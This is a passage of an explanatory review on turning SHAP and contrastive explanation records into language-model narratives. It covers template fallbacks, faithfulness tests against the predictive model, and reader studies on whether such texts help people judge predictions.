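If a programmer mixes up the two classes when writing a template, every text will give the wrong direction, whereas a language model's mistake usually affects only some of the texts. The template error is much easier to find, though, because a few test records with known answers would reveal it, and one correction fixes every later text.

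When the set of cases is small and fixed, a person can approve whole texts in advance. The exercise study would have needed about 98 texts if everyone saw the same characters. An exercise scientist could have read them all before the study began, and the study could have kept GPT-4's fluent prose.

### Errors that remain

| Error | Revision loop | Placeholders for numbers | Placeholders for numbers and key words | Approved template |
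|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied number | Rarer | Impossible if code bans typed digits | Impossible if code bans typed digits | Impossible |
| Number from the wrong field | Rarer | Possible | Possible | Only if the template is faulty |
| Wrong direction | Rarer | Possible | Possible only through the surrounding words | Only if the template is faulty |
| Invented reason for the prediction | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only if a person approved it |
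| False background statement | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only if a person approved it |
| Record that misdescribes the predictive model | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A builder could combine these measures by using placeholders for the numbers and directions, then running an extractor on the finished text to catch surrounding words that contradict them.

### Choosing between them

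Templates suit high-stakes uses, especially when every case has the same features. A lender's rejection notice has to give the right reasons, but it doesn't have to read well as a story. The case for templates is stronger when there are many notices. Claude's best loop left 3 flags in 100 narratives, and majority voting reduced this to one. Even at a 1% error rate, a lender that sends 100,000 notices a year would send 1,000 with an error, far too many for staff to find by reading. Approving a few dozen template sentences takes the same effort however many notices the lender sends.

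When cases are few and the stakes are high, a person can check each text. A hospital team that discusses ten patients a week could have a language model write the explanations and a doctor compare each one with the record. However, the study of basketball summaries suggests that people miss errors even when the source is easy to see.

Language models are better suited than templates to varied subjects, because nobody can write a template for every film or job applicant. An imperfect film explanation also does little harm, so free prose with placeholders for the facts and an automatic check is probably enough there.

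Many systems fall somewhere in between, and a fallback lets them use fluent text when it passes and a plain template when it doesn't:

1. Code looks for records that need special treatment, such as one in which no feature supports the decision.
2. The language model writes the text, and code fills in the placeholders.
3. An extractor and code compare the text with the record.
4. If the check fails, the critic sends instructions and the writer gets up to two more attempts.
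5. If the last attempt fails, the reader gets the template.

Zytek and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which the system hides any narrative that gets a poor grade and shows the usual graph of SHAP values instead. The graph may suit data scientists, but a loan applicant would probably find a few plain sentences more useful.

The fallback also makes false alarms less harmful, since the reader only gets a duller text, but a missed error still gives the reader a false one. The check can therefore be strict. For example, a builder using five extractors could show the narrative only if all five agree that it matches the record, instead of taking a majority vote. This would replace more correct narratives with the template, but nobody has yet measured how many.

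Some groups may get the template more often than others. In the fairness study, errors were concentrated in surprising records, which were more common among women in one dataset and among students in poor health in another. A builder should count how often each group gets the template. If the rates differ a lot, giving everyone the template may be fairer than giving some people a fluent explanation and others a list.

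## Testing the explanation against the predictive model

A text can match its record in every rank, sign and value and still be wrong about the predictive model, because the record may be wrong. Comparing the text with the record doesn't test whether the record describes the model correctly.

Suppose a record gives the right direction for a feature in 90% of cases, and the text follows the record in 95%. If the errors are independent, the record is right and the text follows it in 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. If the record were right only 60% of the time, that figure would fall to 57%, but the text would still match the record in 95% of cases. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their scores measure faithfulness to the predictive model only if the SHAP table is itself fully faithful.

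The errors may not be independent, though. Language models sometimes replace a surprising direction with the expected one, and a surprising direction is sometimes a mistake in the record. When both occur, the text contradicts its record but happens to be right about the predictive model.

### When the record is exact

A linear score like the one in the exercise study is the sum of its terms, so the first link can be exact. The terms also show how the scores would change if the case changed. With the invented weights from Natalie's example, pilates scores 1 point higher than resistance training. If she no longer wanted flexibility, that term would be 0 for both exercises, and resistance training would score 2 points higher than pilates.

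A full set of SHAP values adds up to the prediction for any predictive model, so the table of values looks equally exact for every model. *Quality Without Usefulness* notes that an algorithm can compute the values exactly for models built from decision trees. But each value is an average, so even an exact value can be a poor guide to a particular case.

For example, a hypothetical model predicts delivery times from two features: whether a courier delivers the order and whether the customer lives nearby. Couriers take one day wherever the customer lives. Without a courier, nearby customers collect their orders the same day and distant customers wait for the post.

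| | Courier | No courier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lives nearby | 1 day | 0 days |
| Customer lives far away | 1 day | 4 days |

If all four kinds of order are equally common, the average is 1.5 days. The model predicts 1 day for an order that a courier delivers to a nearby customer. With two features, a SHAP value is the average of two differences, one from adding the feature first and one from adding it second.

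- Adding "courier" first changes the expected time from 1.5 days to 1. Adding it after "nearby" changes it from 0.5 to 1. The average of −0.5 and +0.5 is 0.
- Adding "nearby" first changes the expected time from 1.5 days to 0.5. Adding it after "courier" changes nothing. The average of −1 and 0 is −0.5.

The values add up to the predicted one day (1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1). A language model that receives them will probably write that the order is half a day faster than average because the customer lives nearby, and that the courier made no difference. This explanation matches the record, but the prediction would still be one day if the customer lived far away, and it would change to zero if the courier were cancelled.

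### Reasons to doubt a SHAP table

The critiques of SHAP by Huang and Marques-Silva that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite, including *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, are based on results like this. A defender of SHAP could reply that living nearby does shorten the predicted time on average, across orders with and without a courier, and that the table shows this average correctly. The mistake would then be in the word "because", which readers will take as a claim about this order. That seems right, but it doesn't help a presentation layer much, since readers usually want to know about their own case.

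Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took the idea for their rank and sign measures from work by Krishna and colleagues on this "disagreement problem". A builder could also use the measures to compare a SHAP table with a LIME table for the same case before generating any text. A difference wouldn't show which table is wrong, and both could be right answers to different questions, but it would be a reason not to write a confident narrative from either one.

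A dishonest builder can also design a model to mislead the explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built deliberately discriminatory classifiers and removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking in 84% to 100% of cases, and in 67% to 71% with a second variant. A narrative written from such a ranking could pass every check against the record while hiding the real reason for the decision.

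These figures show how someone can make SHAP mislead on purpose, not how often it misleads by accident. They apply to Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, and not to the exact algorithm for trees. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. For a builder explaining their own model in good faith, the delivery example is probably the more relevant warning. A regulator who receives only the narratives has to consider deliberate manipulation as well.

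### A record of the wrong model

The arithmetic in the exercise study was exact. But on the four tasks where Buçinca and colleagues made the recommender err, it chose using laypeople's weights, while the record described the expert's scoring function. The contrast option also came from the laypeople's weights and was the next wrong answer in their ranking. The appendix's only contrastive prompt introduces the differing concepts with "According to the expert's function".

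To see what such a text explains, suppose the recommender had wrongly chosen resistance training for Natalie, with aerobics as the contrast option. Suppose also that aerobics counts for flexibility but not muscle, resistance training counts for muscle but not flexibility, and the two are otherwise equal. The expert's weights are still 1.0 for muscle and 1.5 for flexibility, while the laypeople's are 1.5 for muscle and 1.0 for flexibility.

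| Resistance training minus aerobics | Expert's weights | Laypeople's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Flexibility | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Sum | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Both columns produce the same lists, with resistance training better for muscle and aerobics better for flexibility, because the lists keep only the signs of the weights. The lists would differ only if a concept's weight had a different sign in the two models, or was zero in one of them. So the individual comparisons in the text may well have been true of both models.

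The text goes wrong in its conclusion. The prompt tells GPT-4 to explain why resistance training is better than aerobics, but the expert's function ranks aerobics higher. The system chose resistance training because the laypeople's weights put muscle above flexibility, and the record doesn't contain this reason. The text would explain where an expert sees advantages in a layperson's choice rather than why the system made it.

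Buçinca and colleagues write that on these tasks the contrast option was "an even worse choice" than the recommendation. That may have been true of the four characters they used, but their procedure doesn't guarantee it. The procedure selects the exercise that laypeople are next most likely to choose, and the expert could rank that exercise above the recommended one. The software may also have differed from the published description.

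The same thing could happen by accident, for example if someone updates a predictive model and the explanation code keeps using the old one. Code can catch many such mismatches by checking a sum. For a contrastive record, the differences should add up to a positive number, so a total of −1.0 means that the weights in the contrast step can't be the ones used to make the choice. For a SHAP table, the base level plus all the values should equal the predictive model's output. The delivery table passes this test, so the sum shows only that the record belongs to the right model and case.

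### Changing what the text calls decisive

Comparing the text directly with the predictive model's behaviour, without using the record, tests both links at once. The simplest way to do this is to change an input described as decisive in the text and run the predictive model again.

In the delivery example, the text gives the customer's location as the reason for the prediction. Changing the location leaves the prediction at one day, so the text fails the test. In the original example, Natalie's text gives the goal of flexibility as the reason for the recommendation, and it passes because removing that goal reverses the recommendation. The same test would suit the loan narrative that recommended a shorter term.

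An explanation can still be right if changing a feature it cites leaves the prediction the same. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough for a rejection, fixing one won't change the decision, even though both are fair reasons for it. Looking at the predicted probability instead of the decision helps, as does changing the two features together. The new values also have to be realistic, because a predictive model's output for a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience is little evidence of how it scores real applicants.

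Changing any feature is likely to move the prediction somewhat, so the test needs a comparison. A builder could change each feature the text names, and an equal number it doesn't name, by similar amounts relative to their usual ranges. If changing the named features doesn't move the prediction more than changing the others, the text hasn't identified what matters for this case.

Fredes and Vitrià ran a looser version of this test. They had GPT-4o construct altered rows from the finished explanations, but a row could change several features at once, so a success doesn't confirm each reason in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, He and Martens, and Zytek and colleagues compared their narratives with the SHAP table and didn't rerun the predictive model on altered cases.

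### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation of a predictive model should also help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. To test it, they give a person or a language model a case, the predictive model's output and the explanation, and ask for a prediction of the output for an altered version of the case. Chen and colleagues applied this measure to LLMs that explain their own answers.

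*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accuracy with the explanation isn't enough, because the predictor may do just as well without it. Most people would guess that a larger debt makes a loan less likely, for instance. The useful figure is therefore the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

#### Texts written from SHAP tables

*Quality Without Usefulness* applies the idea to texts about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, the researchers changed the three features with the largest SHAP values and reran the predictive model. Depending on which features these were, the changes included raising or lowering earlier weeks' consumption by 25%, shifting the week of the year by 13 and adding two public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had to predict whether the new forecast would be higher,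 lower or within 5% of the old one.

The judges were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP table alone and 57.9% of the time with the text added, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers compare these figures with a chance level of 33%, but 28 of the 60 forecasts went up, so a judge who always answered "higher" would have scored 46.7%, which is not much worse than either result.

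The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the writing. When several inputs change at once, their effects can cancel out, and a SHAP table doesn't show how the forecast responds to a change in any one input. The study is also small, and its interval for the text's effect runs from slightly lowering the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

More importantly, the judges saw the SHAP table in both conditions, so the result shows only that the text added little to the table. Most readers of a narrative never see the table. In another experiment, the researchers excluded conditions with the text but no table, arguing that the text would leak the SHAP values. A presentation layer exists to pass on that information, so its builder most needs results from the excluded conditions.

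#### The same evidence in two wordings

A related experiment suggests that putting the record into words can lose much of what it contains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) explains how three small language models answer questions about a passage. An attribution method, which plays the same role as SHAP, finds the sentences in the passage that most influenced an answer. Then either a template quotes the top sentence, or GPT-4o mini rewrites the same kind of evidence as one concise, fluent sentence without adding anything. GPT-5-mini acts as a judge and predicts how the model will answer a different question about the same passage.

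The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the judge's exact-match accuracy over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Model being explained | Template quoting the top sentence | Rewrite by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +16.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.7 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +9.9 | +2.2 |

Templates that named only a single word gained almost nothing, so the full sentence seems to matter more than fluency. A language model asked to be concise may leave out details that a reader needs to make predictions. The models tested answer questions and the judge isn't a person, so the gap may be smaller for narratives about loans or exercises. These results are still a reason to test a plain template alongside the fluent text.

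Hong and Roth also tested whether the gain was specific to the model being explained. When Llama reasoned step by step before answering, its reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information that would help with any model doing the task. Similarly, a reader who learns from a narrative that households use more electricity in winter will get better at predicting any sensible forecast, even if the narrative is wrong about the forecast it explains.

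Results are mixed for LLMs that explain their own behaviour with no separate record. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that such explanations help. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the models had extra training, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong. A builder should therefore test explanations with more than one predictor, preferably including some people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models as predictors, with and without the explanation.

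#### A test for narratives

For a narrative, the following comparison would separate the two links. The predictor always receives the original case, its prediction and the altered case.

| What the predictor also receives | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how far general knowledge goes |
| The record | Shows how much the record helps |
| The text without the record | Shows how much of that help survives the writing |
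| A text about another predictive model for the same task | Shows how much of the help is general |

Suppose the predictor gets 60 of 100 altered cases right with neither the record nor the text, 70 with the record, and 64 with the text. The text preserves four of the record's ten additional correct answers. If the record doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy, better writing won't help, and the builder needs a different kind of record.

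The altered cases should include some where the predictive model's behavior contradicts common belief. One example is the effect of work experience in the Saudi employee data, which GPT-4o mini's narratives usually reversed. A predictor who trusted those narratives would probably get such cases wrong. When the model behaves as most people expect, the predictor could do well without reading the text.

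### Flipping and swapping the record

When a narrative gives the right direction for a feature, the language model may have taken it from the record or from general knowledge. The two agree on ordinary records, so a high score doesn't show which one the model used. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by flipping every sign and reversing the order of the features, which changes the record but not general knowledge.

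In the loan data, the four language models changed back a larger share of the directions than they did overall, from 21% for Mistral Large to 40% for Llama 3 70B. But they nearly always followed the false order, with only 1% to 6% of the ranks matching the original table, so general knowledge seems to have affected the directions much more than the ranking.

The share of directions that come from general knowledge may be lower on unaltered tables, because flipping every sign creates many effects that are hard to explain. In a less extreme test, a builder could flip one sign at a time in a set of test records and count how often the text changes to match. The language models in the experiment date from 2024, so anyone using a newer one should run the test again.

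The results also show why the two links need separate tests. When a language model changed a flipped direction back, its statement contradicted the record it had received but agreed with the original SHAP table. The statement could have passed a test that compared it only with the predictive model's behaviour.

Another test leaves the record unchanged and swaps the finished text for one about a different case. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, judges estimated how far each electricity forecast would be from the true value by choosing one of four error sizes. They were right 45.0% of the time with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with a text about a different week, and none of the differences was significant. The judges had the SHAP table and the model's usual error figures in every condition, so they may not have needed the text. Still, if readers do equally well with a text about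 another case, there is no evidence that they use what the right text says about theirs.

### When the prediction itself is unreliable

Both links can hold even when the prediction is worthless. In a further experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness*, the researchers replaced earlier weeks' consumption with values that made no sense for the season, low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. They reran the predictive model and SHAP and had the language models write new texts, which described the new SHAP values as if they were sensible. The judges then had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

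| Share of forecasts flagged as unreliable | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Normal weeks | 5.0% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that the texts gave false reassurance. The texts seem to have made the judges more trusting in general, since the judges also flagged fewer of the normal weeks (second row). They don't seem to have become worse at telling altered weeks from normal ones. Without the text, the odds of a flag were about 8 times as high for altered weeks as for normal ones, and with it they were about 10 times as high. But the missed warnings matter more in practice, because a reader who trusts an unreliable forecast may act on it.

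Narrating the SHAP values better can't solve this, because the values correctly describe what the predictive model did with bad inputs. The researchers suggest putting a separate warning before the narrative when an input falls outside the range in the training data. For the electricity forecasts, that range would have to be seasonal, since a figure normal in July can be impossible in January.

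## Testing whether the explanations help readers

An explanation can describe the predictive model correctly and still not help its readers, who may skip it, misunderstand it or trust it too much. To find out whether it helps, someone has to give it to readers and see what they do.

### What people learned from the exercise texts

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the answers of 628. Each participant chose exercises for 24 characters: five without help as a pre-test, 14 in the main block, and five without help as a post-test. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups, which differed only in the main block.

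| Group | What participants saw in the main block | People | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The character only | 87 | 0.32 |
| One-sided | A recommendation and reasons for it | 138 | 0.39 |
| Predicted contrast | A comparison with the exercise that people would probably choose | 125 | 0.47 |
| Random contrast | A comparison with a random exercise | 146 | 0.41 |
| Own answer | A comparison with the participant's own first choice | 132 | 0.43 |

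The group sizes follow from the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests. The learning score is the share of right answers in the post-test, adjusted for the pre-test. Guessing among the seven exercises would give 0.14.

People who read the predicted contrast learned significantly more than people who read one-sided texts, with a difference of 0.08, or 0.4 of a task on a five-task test. One-sided texts didn't do significantly better than no AI. Even comparing the recommendation with the participant's actual answer didn't do significantly better than a one-sided text.

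The comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable. The researchers excluded people who answered very fast or took very long, and in the AI groups they also excluded those who scored below 20%. If they divided the 800 recruits equally, the no-AI group lost 73 of its 160 members, while the other groups lost between 14 and 35 each. This may have happened because people with no explanation to read answered faster. The groups with one-sided and contrastive texts had the same exclusion rules, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

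#### Following good and bad advice

The better learning didn't significantly reduce accuracy in the main block. Participants got 56% of these tasks right with the predicted contrast and 58% with one-sided texts, compared with about 31% without AI. But the simulated system was right on 71.4% of tasks, so someone who copied every recommendation would have scored higher than all these groups.

On the four tasks where the system was wrong, participants with AI support got 14% right, about half the 29% that people got right alone. They accepted 58% of the wrong recommendations in both the one-sided and the predicted-contrast groups, 54% in the random-contrast group, and 59% in the group that answered first. Judging from the overall accuracy, they accepted roughly 73% of the right ones. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and the contrast didn't noticeably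 help.

The design may have hidden a benefit, because the contrast option was also wrong on those four tasks. When readers rejected the recommendation, they chose the contrast option more often than people who hadn't seen it named, and they did so at similar rates whether it was a sensible alternative or a random one. Naming an option therefore seems to work as a suggestion. A correct contrast option might help some readers choose correctly when the recommendation is wrong, but the experiment had no such cases.

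The benefit also depended on the reader. Buçinca and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking, a person's readiness to weigh evidence against their own beliefs. People high on this scale scored 0.52 in learning with the predicted contrast and 0.40 with one-sided texts. People low on it gained little from the contrast, scoring 0.42 with it and 0.38 with one-sided texts.

All of this happened in a single session. The researchers say they don't know whether the learning lasts, or whether experts would learn the same way about their own field.

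### Contrast or computed concepts

The group that read the contrastive texts may have learned more because those texts were better grounded, rather than because of the contrast. GPT-4 wrote them from computed lists of concepts, but had to guess the reasons in the one-sided texts that the other group read.

Either difference could matter, because the correct post-test answer was the exercise that the expert's scoring function ranked highest. Participants had to know which concepts outweigh others to find it. A reader can learn such a trade-off from Natalie's contrastive text, but not from her one-sided text, which presents pilates as good for both muscle and flexibility. A one-sided text based on computed scores could have mentioned that pilates does badly on muscle.

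The group with random contrasts helps to separate the two explanations, but only in part.

| Contrast option | Without computed concepts | With computed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | Not tested |
| Random exercise | Not tested | 0.41 |
| Predicted choice | Not tested | 0.47 |

The random contrast came out only 0.02 above the one-sided texts, though the paper reports no direct test of this difference. This suggests that the choice of contrast option produced most of the gain, because if the computed concepts had, the random contrast should have done nearly as well as the predicted one. However, the gap between the random and predicted contrasts was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A pointless comparison could also distract readers and cancel out a benefit from better grounding.

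An experiment that filled the top right cell would be much more informative. The scoring function already gives a weighted score for each concept of the chosen option, so code could give GPT-4 a list of the concepts on which pilates scores well or badly for Natalie, without a second exercise. If people learned as much from that text as from the predicted contrast, the builder could drop the human model. Filling the middle column would require a prompt that names two exercises and leaves GPT-4 to guess how they differ.

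Two smaller differences would remain. Contrastive texts are shorter, and the interface told only some readers what "many people" would choose. A careful test would use texts of similar length and show every reader the statement about "many people".

### What "convincing" measured

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys on the stories that GPT-4 wrote from counterfactual records and SHAP tables.

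| Readers | Kept after checks | What they judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, images | 82 of 160 | A story about a misclassified image, against their own explanation | 75.4% found the story at least as convincing |
| Lay readers, SHAP | 66 of 70 | A story on its own | 93.2% of answers called it convincing |
| Data scientists, SHAP | 36 of 49 | A story with the SHAP values and a plot | 77.8% of answers called it convincing |
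| Lay readers, loans | 68 of 75 | Stories and SHAP plots, with comprehension questions | Better on two questions of four |

The 93.2% comes from a yes-or-no question on whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. These readers saw the features and the story but no SHAP values, so they could judge whether the reasons sounded sensible, but not whether they were the reasons behind the prediction. Data scientists who could look at the SHAP values said yes less often, and five of them objected that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts. The difference may also reflect their background, since no group of data scientists saw the stories without SHAP values.

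An explanation can convince readers and still contain a factual error. Martens and colleagues describe their stories as understandable, natural and detailed enough to satisfy non-experts. They may well be right, but in one published story GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant lived in "their own house", while the table printed above it shows that he rents.

The image survey included LLMstories, in which GPT-4 guessed the reasons without a counterfactual record. Readers found 66.8% of these stories at least as convincing as their own explanation, only about nine percentage points fewer than when GPT-4 had the record. The researchers compared both results with 50%, a low baseline because ties count in the story's favour. If readers chose at random between worse, equal and better, two-thirds of their answers would count as successes, about the same share as for LLMstories. Readers also spent an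 average of five seconds on a story, compared with 68 seconds on writing their own explanation.

#### Professionals judging for others

The data scientists rated the stories twice, once for their own use and once for a general audience. Only 38.9% agreed that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% thought the stories would do this for other people. 61.1% would use the stories themselves, and 83.3% would use them to explain a prediction to non-specialists. Six saw little added value because the plot already contained the same information. One pointed out that correcting a finished story is easier than writing one from the numbers.

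The data scientists are professionals, but they would not be the ones acting on the explanations. A doctor or a loan officer knows the subject but may know little about SHAP, so a data scientist's opinion is weak evidence of what would help them. The researchers also recruited the data scientists from their own network. They suggest a study with subject experts as a next step.

#### Comprehension

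The loan survey asked each question twice, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Question | With a story | With a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would probably affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (counts as right if it matches the predictive model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

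The differences on the top two questions are statistically significant. The prompt told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so readers could answer the summary question by matching one sentence with another, which isn't possible with a plot. That makes the 50-point gain on that question less impressive. The question about changed features comes closer to testing whether readers understand the predictive model, and the stories gained 16 points on it. Each question concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may reflect easier or harder cases.

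The stories made no difference to the loan decisions. People agreed with the predictive model less than half the time with either format, and agreeing with it isn't necessarily the right decision.

72.1% of the readers favoured the stories for speed, yet they took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a story than with a plot. The difference wasn't significant, but it gives no evidence that the stories were faster. The survey didn't include a plain written list of reasons, so it can't rule out that people find SHAP plots hard and would do as well with any readable text as with a story.

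### Language models in place of readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* reports the least encouraging results, but it used language models as readers instead of people. The same models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had written the texts about electricity forecasts. As readers, they made 2,730 judgements across five experiments and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Right without text | Right with text | Confidence without text | Confidence with text |
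|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, with a placebo group added | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise unreliable forecasts (altered weeks) | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The texts didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the first four rows, and they significantly reduced it in the last row. In the fourth row's experiment, only the earlier weeks came with texts, so it tested whether readers learned something from the texts that they could apply to a new case, much like the post-test in the exercise study.

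The lack of a significant improvement doesn't show that the texts failed to help. In the fourth experiment, the plausible effects range from slightly lower odds of a right answer to more than four times the odds. The results also vary for reasons unrelated to the texts. The top two rows of the table use the same task, information and texts, yet readers with a text were right 39.2% of the time in one and 47.9% in the other. Unless the prompts differed in some other way, that gap is noise, and it is larger than any of the gains in the table.

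The error task was also too hard to show much about whether the texts helped. The forecast was off by 5% to 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always gave that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time. Readers scored below that in every condition, with or without a text.

#### Confidence and the placebo text

The placebo, a text about a different week, raised readers' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.90. With the right text, average confidence was 3.95, which wasn't significantly different from the placebo result. The researchers conclude that the presence of a text makes readers more confident, whatever it contains.

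That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance, and the increase with the right text was significant in this experiment but not in the other one with the same task. Much of the rise in confidence came before readers saw any text. Confidence rose from 3.33 with the features alone to 3.81 once they also had SHAP values and the predictive model's usual error figures, so that information can inflate confidence even without text.

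The researchers suspect that people would do worse than their language models, because fluent text tends to sway people. They cite Shymanski and colleagues, who found that users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones. But people could also benefit more than the models, because a language model can presumably read a SHAP table without help. The lay readers in the loan survey picked the right summary only a third of the time when they had a plot, so they could still learn something from a text that only repeats the SHAP values.

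### Chatting with the explanation

A chat lets readers ask about whatever they didn't understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people decide on loan applications. The 306 participants first judged each of ten applications alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the recommendation of a system that was right 70% of the time.

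One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and a counterfactual. Two groups used the same methods through a chat with fixed buttons, and one of the chats kept returning to the features the participant had named as important. The last group could type any question to GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put their output into prose, much as a presentation layer does.

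| Group | Accuracy | Switched when wrong at first and the system was right | Kept a right first answer when the system was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat about the participant's own features | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

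Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the system alone. The explanations mostly made people agree with the system. When the system contradicted a correct first answer, people who saw no explanation kept their answer more than half the time, while those who chatted with GPT-4 almost always gave it up. The GPT-4 group kept correct answers significantly less often than the dashboard group and spent nearly twice as long on the study.

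The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on few cases. The system was wrong on only three tasks in ten, and those tasks count only when the participant had started with the right answer. The GPT-4 group was also a follow-up that was not in the preregistered plan. But all four groups with explanations show the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, participants understood more with the chat than with the dashboard. The statistical test doesn't support this, because the dashboard and the two button chats did not differ significantly. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the others on the objective measure, which compares the three features a participant relied on with the SHAP ranking. A low score isn't clear proof of misunderstanding, because the participant may have had sensible criteria of their own.

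He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning people believed they understood the system better than they did. Fluent answers from GPT-4 may strengthen this illusion. We can't tell from the scores alone whether people were persuaded by false statements or by true ones that sounded more decisive than they were.

#### When chatting helped

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a better result on a different task in *Conversational Explanations*. Sixty people without a background in AI saw explanations of image classifiers, mostly pictures that highlight the parts of an image that mattered. They had to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. All three gave the same answers on the five images shown, so participants could use only the explanations to tell which was best.

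A third of the participants then chatted with LLaVa-1.5, an open language model that accepts images. Another third chatted with EMCEE, a version of LLaVa-1.5 that the researchers had trained on artificial conversations after removing answers that seemed false. The rest reread the material for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test. The figures below are averages over four explanation methods.

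| Group | Picked the best classifier, before → after | Trust (1 to 7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| Chat with LLaVa-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| Chat with EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 4.1 → 5.0 |

Chatting with EMCEE helped people read the explanations, while rereading them barely helped. Trust also rose, although annotators judged only about 83% of a sample of EMCEE's answers to be factually correct. The figure for LLaVa-1.5 was 72%.

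Trusting the explanations was the right thing to do in this task, because Zhang and colleagues chose images on which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept a prediction. The two studies' findings are therefore compatible. A chat may teach people what an explanation means and also make them too willing to accept a wrong recommendation that comes with one. The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had only 20 people, with five for each explanation method.

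### Designing a reader test

A test should compare the text with other alternatives, not only with no explanation. The next table lists a minimal set of groups for a test in which participants accept or reject a recommendation.

| What readers see besides the recommendation | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether any explanation changes decisions |
| The record as a plain, labelled list | Whether readers need prose |
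| A placebo text | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of a text |
| The text | The effect of the finished system |

A text about another case works as a placebo for language models that judge forecasts of one household, but a human reader would notice if Natalie's explanation described a young man who likes boxing. A better placebo would be as long as the usual explanation and repeat her description and the recommendation, with a few true remarks about exercise but nothing about why the system chose pilates.

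#### Wrong predictions

The test has to include enough wrong predictions to show whether readers can spot them. If a predictive model is right 95% of the time, a session with 20 cases will contain only about one error. The builder can include more errors than usual and then weight the results to match the model's true error rate. It's best to use errors that the predictive model really makes, with the record it produces for them. In the exercise study, the wrong recommendations were popular choices among laypeople, which may have made them unusually tempting.

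The results should show separately how often readers accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. A text that merely persuades will raise both rates, while one that helps readers judge will widen the gap between them, which was about 15 points in the exercise study (73% against 58%). The builder should also compute the score a reader would get by copying every recommendation, since aided readers can beat unaided people and still score lower than that.

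Some texts should contain a false statement, such as a reversed direction for one feature. This would show whether readers notice the kind of error that language models make, and whether it changes their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues warn that a design that teaches people well could also teach them misinformation, though they haven't tested this. Participants who read false texts would need to be told afterwards which statements were false.

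#### Liking and learning

Readers' ratings are worth collecting, but only after they have made their decisions, and never as a substitute for measuring those decisions. In the exercise study, how much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. A score that included trust in the AI correlated with accuracy (r = 0.26) and almost as strongly with acceptance of wrong advice (r = 0.22). A high trust rating therefore doesn't show whether people trusted the system when they should have.

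Ratings still matter for whether people will use the system. People who had to answer before seeing the comparison felt less competent and less free than those who saw it immediately, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

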